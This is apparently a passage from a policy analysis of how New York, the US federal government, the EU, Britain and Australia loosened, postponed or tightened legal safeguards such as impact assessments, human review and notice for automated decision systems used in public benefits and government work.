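The original version of the New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2023) barred state agencies from buying or using a system for delivering benefits unless a trained person with authority to change its decisions reviewed them. The agency also had to send its impact assessment to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before launch. These duties were due to start a year after the governor signed the act.

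The state repealed them within two months. The Manhattan Institute explains that New York governors often agree privately with legislative leaders to amend a bill as a condition of signing it. Governor Kathy Hochul has done this with about one in seven bills, roughly twice her predecessor's rate. In a memorandum for the February 2025 amendments, the sponsor called some of the original provisions unnecessarily burdensome. This was a prediction, because no agency had yet carried out those provisions.

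The amendments replaced the two duties with requirements that agencies publish a yearly list of the tools they use in employment decisions and that the state keep an inventory of its AI systems. S822, as published by the New York State Senate, excludes basic calculations and simple rule-based systems from that inventory, so a formula like Robodebt's would probably not appear in it.

Legislators then voted to bring the assessments back. S7599-C passed the Senate by 59 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 143 to 2, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). Its companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), extended the duty from state agencies to cities, counties, school districts and public universities.

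The 2025 text was less carefully drafted than the 2024 act. Section 402 of the 2024 act banned certain uses without human review, and the act required assessments for systems "permitted" under that section. The 2025 text kept the wording of the assessment requirement but changed the section number to 502. The new section 502 only required agencies to publish a list of their tools, so it did not permit or ban anything. An agency could have disputed which tools needed an assessment and whether the law required human review at all.

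### Why the online code still showed the duties

New York repealed a set of requirements for automated decision systems in February 2026. Section 1 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) repeals all of Article 5, which contained the assessments and the clause requiring agencies to stop using biased tools. BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026) shows that the governor signed the act on February 13.

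Two weeks later, the New York State Senate's *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026), a page of its online code, still listed Article 5 with a note that it would be repealed on July 1, 2028. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503 Impact assessments* copied the text and the note from the Senate's site. A reader of either page would reasonably conclude that agencies had to do assessments until 2028.

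The note probably comes from section 17 of the February act, which sets that expiry date for the whole December 2025 act. Whoever updated the code seems to have applied section 17 but missed section 1. The signed act prevails over the website, so the assessment duty and the rule on biased tools are no longer law.

The act's timing clause is confusing but leads to the same result. The repeal takes effect on the same date as the December act, and section 17 removes the one-year delay that the December act had given Article 5, so the article was repealed as soon as it took effect. Even if the delay had remained, the repeal would have taken effect on the same day as the duties. New York State Senate's *Section 501 Definitions* (2025), an earlier page of the code, gives that day as December 12, 2026.

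The February act also repealed a second planned inventory, which would have covered automated decision-making tools in general. The inventory of AI systems survives.

### Who the surviving law protects

Protections for public employees have lasted much better. Agencies may not use AI in a way that causes employees to lose their jobs, cuts their hours or transfers their existing duties to software. According to the Manhattan Institute, these provisions were added to the original bill three days before it passed. The last two acts extended them to most public employers in the state. The Institute opposes the provisions and describes the result as a job-protection law. The statutes support its chronology but don't show why the governor and legislators made the deals they did.

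Kristen Gonzalez, the act's Senate sponsor, and Mario Cilento, who leads the state's AFL-CIO union federation, argued in *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly* (October 2024) for human oversight and for assessments before launch and every two years. They pointed to benefit systems in other states whose errors had led to wrongful denials and expensive repairs. In Route Fifty's *Loading Act's author on New York's AI agenda* (2025), after the assessments were first repealed, Gonzalez presented the amended act mainly as a law on labour protections and disclosure. She also sponsored the bill that restored the assessments, and then the one that repealed them again.

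Public-sector unions valued both parts. PEF (2024), which represents state employees, hoped the original act would bring transparency and praised its approach to "managing the state workforce". NYSUT's *LOADing Act 2* (2025), a teachers' union memo supporting the expansion, argued that people should make decisions that could alter the lives of those they serve. But the memo wrongly stated that the February 2025 amendments had required human review, when they had removed it. An ordinary claimant had little chance of knowing what protection existed if a union lobbying for the law could get this wrong.

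Under the surviving rules, a New York agency can launch a fraud score without testing whether it is biased against claimants, but it may break the law if the score takes over officers' existing job of choosing cases. This protection for state employees, which expires in July 2028, could block a good score as easily as a bad one. It does help claimants in one way, because officers who keep choosing some cases themselves can take over if the agency has to stop using the software.

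### What the American memorandum kept and dropped

The federal safeguards also changed before anyone could learn much from them. OMB's 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which is usually cited as M-24-10, gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to apply its safeguards, seek an extension or waiver, or stop using the AI. On January 23, 2025, less than eight weeks after that deadline, a new president ordered OMB to revise the memorandum within 60 days.

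| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI presumed to need safeguards | AI that controls or significantly influences outcomes in listed areas | AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions in listed areas |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review of risks | At least once a year | On a schedule the agency chooses |
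| Unfair differences between groups | Agencies must assess and mitigate them | Agencies must assess effects on civil rights |
| Telling people about a harmful decision | Required for AI that affects rights | No general duty |
| Opting out | Where practicable | For pilots, when possible |
| Appeals | Required where practicable | Required |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

M-25-21 kept most of the process but weakened several protections for the people affected. It dropped the notice requirement, which makes the appeal process less useful because people who don't know that software influenced a decision are less likely to challenge its output. It also removed the yearly minimum for periodic reviews, so an agency that reassesses a fraud score every four years could comply with the new memorandum but not the old one.

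The new deadline in effect gave agencies another 16 months to adopt safeguards that had been due in December 2024, even for systems already in use. In December 2025 OMB issued another memorandum, M-26-04, on contract terms for language models that agencies buy, but left the safeguards for high-impact AI in place.

### Europe's new deadline

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for its requirements on listed high-risk uses, including public benefits. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, postponed that date to December 2, 2027.

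The European Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the completion of technical standards, with December 2027 as the latest date. Legislators chose a fixed date instead, so agencies can plan for it and standards bodies can't delay the duties further by working slowly. But if the standards are still late, legislators may face pressure to postpone the duties again.

The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use into compliance, so agencies have a reason to launch before the main deadline. A benefits agency that starts using a fraud score in November 2027 could have almost three years to comply, while one that starts in January 2028 would have to comply from the first day.

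The delay is reasonable for duties that depend on agreed technical standards, because agencies would struggle to prove compliance without them. But a public body does not need such standards to describe whom a system might harm or how people can complain, so legislators could have kept the original date for the fundamental rights assessment.

### Britain and Australia

Before February 5, 2026, an organisation in Britain could leave a significant decision entirely to software only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person affected explicitly consented. On that date, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed this restriction for most personal data. Organisations must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

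Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records, so a decision about a disability benefit will often get more protection than one about a parking permit. The change may also affect public agencies less than companies, because a statute could already authorise agencies to automate decisions.

The British change makes human review something a person can request after a decision, rather than a condition of launch. If software wrongly refuses 400 people and 60 of them request a review, 340 remain wrongly refused even if the reviewers correct all 60 decisions. With Parliament's approval, ministers can change parts of these rules by regulation, including what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could set a minimum standard for reviewers, or they could count very little involvement as meaningful.

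Australia has moved slowly towards stricter rules. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in July 2023 that the government consider a legal framework for automated services. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025.

From December 10, 2026, amendments to Australia's Privacy Act will impose a narrower duty on organisations to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make using computer programs and personal information. The duty covers simple programs as well as AI, so it would apply to Robodebt's income averaging. But it would not have stopped the scheme, because an agency can disclose an unlawful calculation and keep using it.

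### Whether evidence played any part

| Change | Effect on duties | Main pressure for change |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2023 and 2025 | Mostly tightened | Problems in applying the directive, news reports and expert advice |
| New York, both repeals | Loosened before the duties began | Private negotiations and concern about burden |
| United States, 2025 | Loosened and postponed | A new administration's policy |
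| European Union, 2026 | Postponed | Missing technical standards |
| Britain, 2026 | Loosened, with safeguards after the decision | A policy of making automation easier |
| Australia, since 2023 | Tightened on disclosure; wider framework proposed | Robodebt and wider privacy reform |

Canada and Australia drew most on experience in changing their requirements. Australia was responding to a disaster, while Canada's reviews dealt with smaller problems, such as a confusing word or an assessment published after launch, and could fix them before they caused a scandal. This makes regular review valuable even when the changes it produces are modest.

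New York ignored some of the evidence it had. In April 2025 the state comptroller found that the state had no working inventory of its AI systems and no process for checking whether agencies followed its existing policy on human oversight, according to the Manhattan Institute. These findings were a good reason to simplify the duties if agencies could not manage them, or to provide staff to enforce them, but the second repeal did neither for impact assessments.

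Even in Canada, the third review mostly examined the directive's wording and coverage. A stronger review would compare what departments predicted before launch with what happened afterwards. This should be possible because the directive already requires departments to report how effective their systems are. The secretariat could pick 20 systems at random and check whether each one's error rate after a year stayed within the range its department had forecast. If 18 did, the testing rules would probably need little change, but if only eight did, the government would have much stronger grounds for tightening them than an expert's opinion or a newspaper story.
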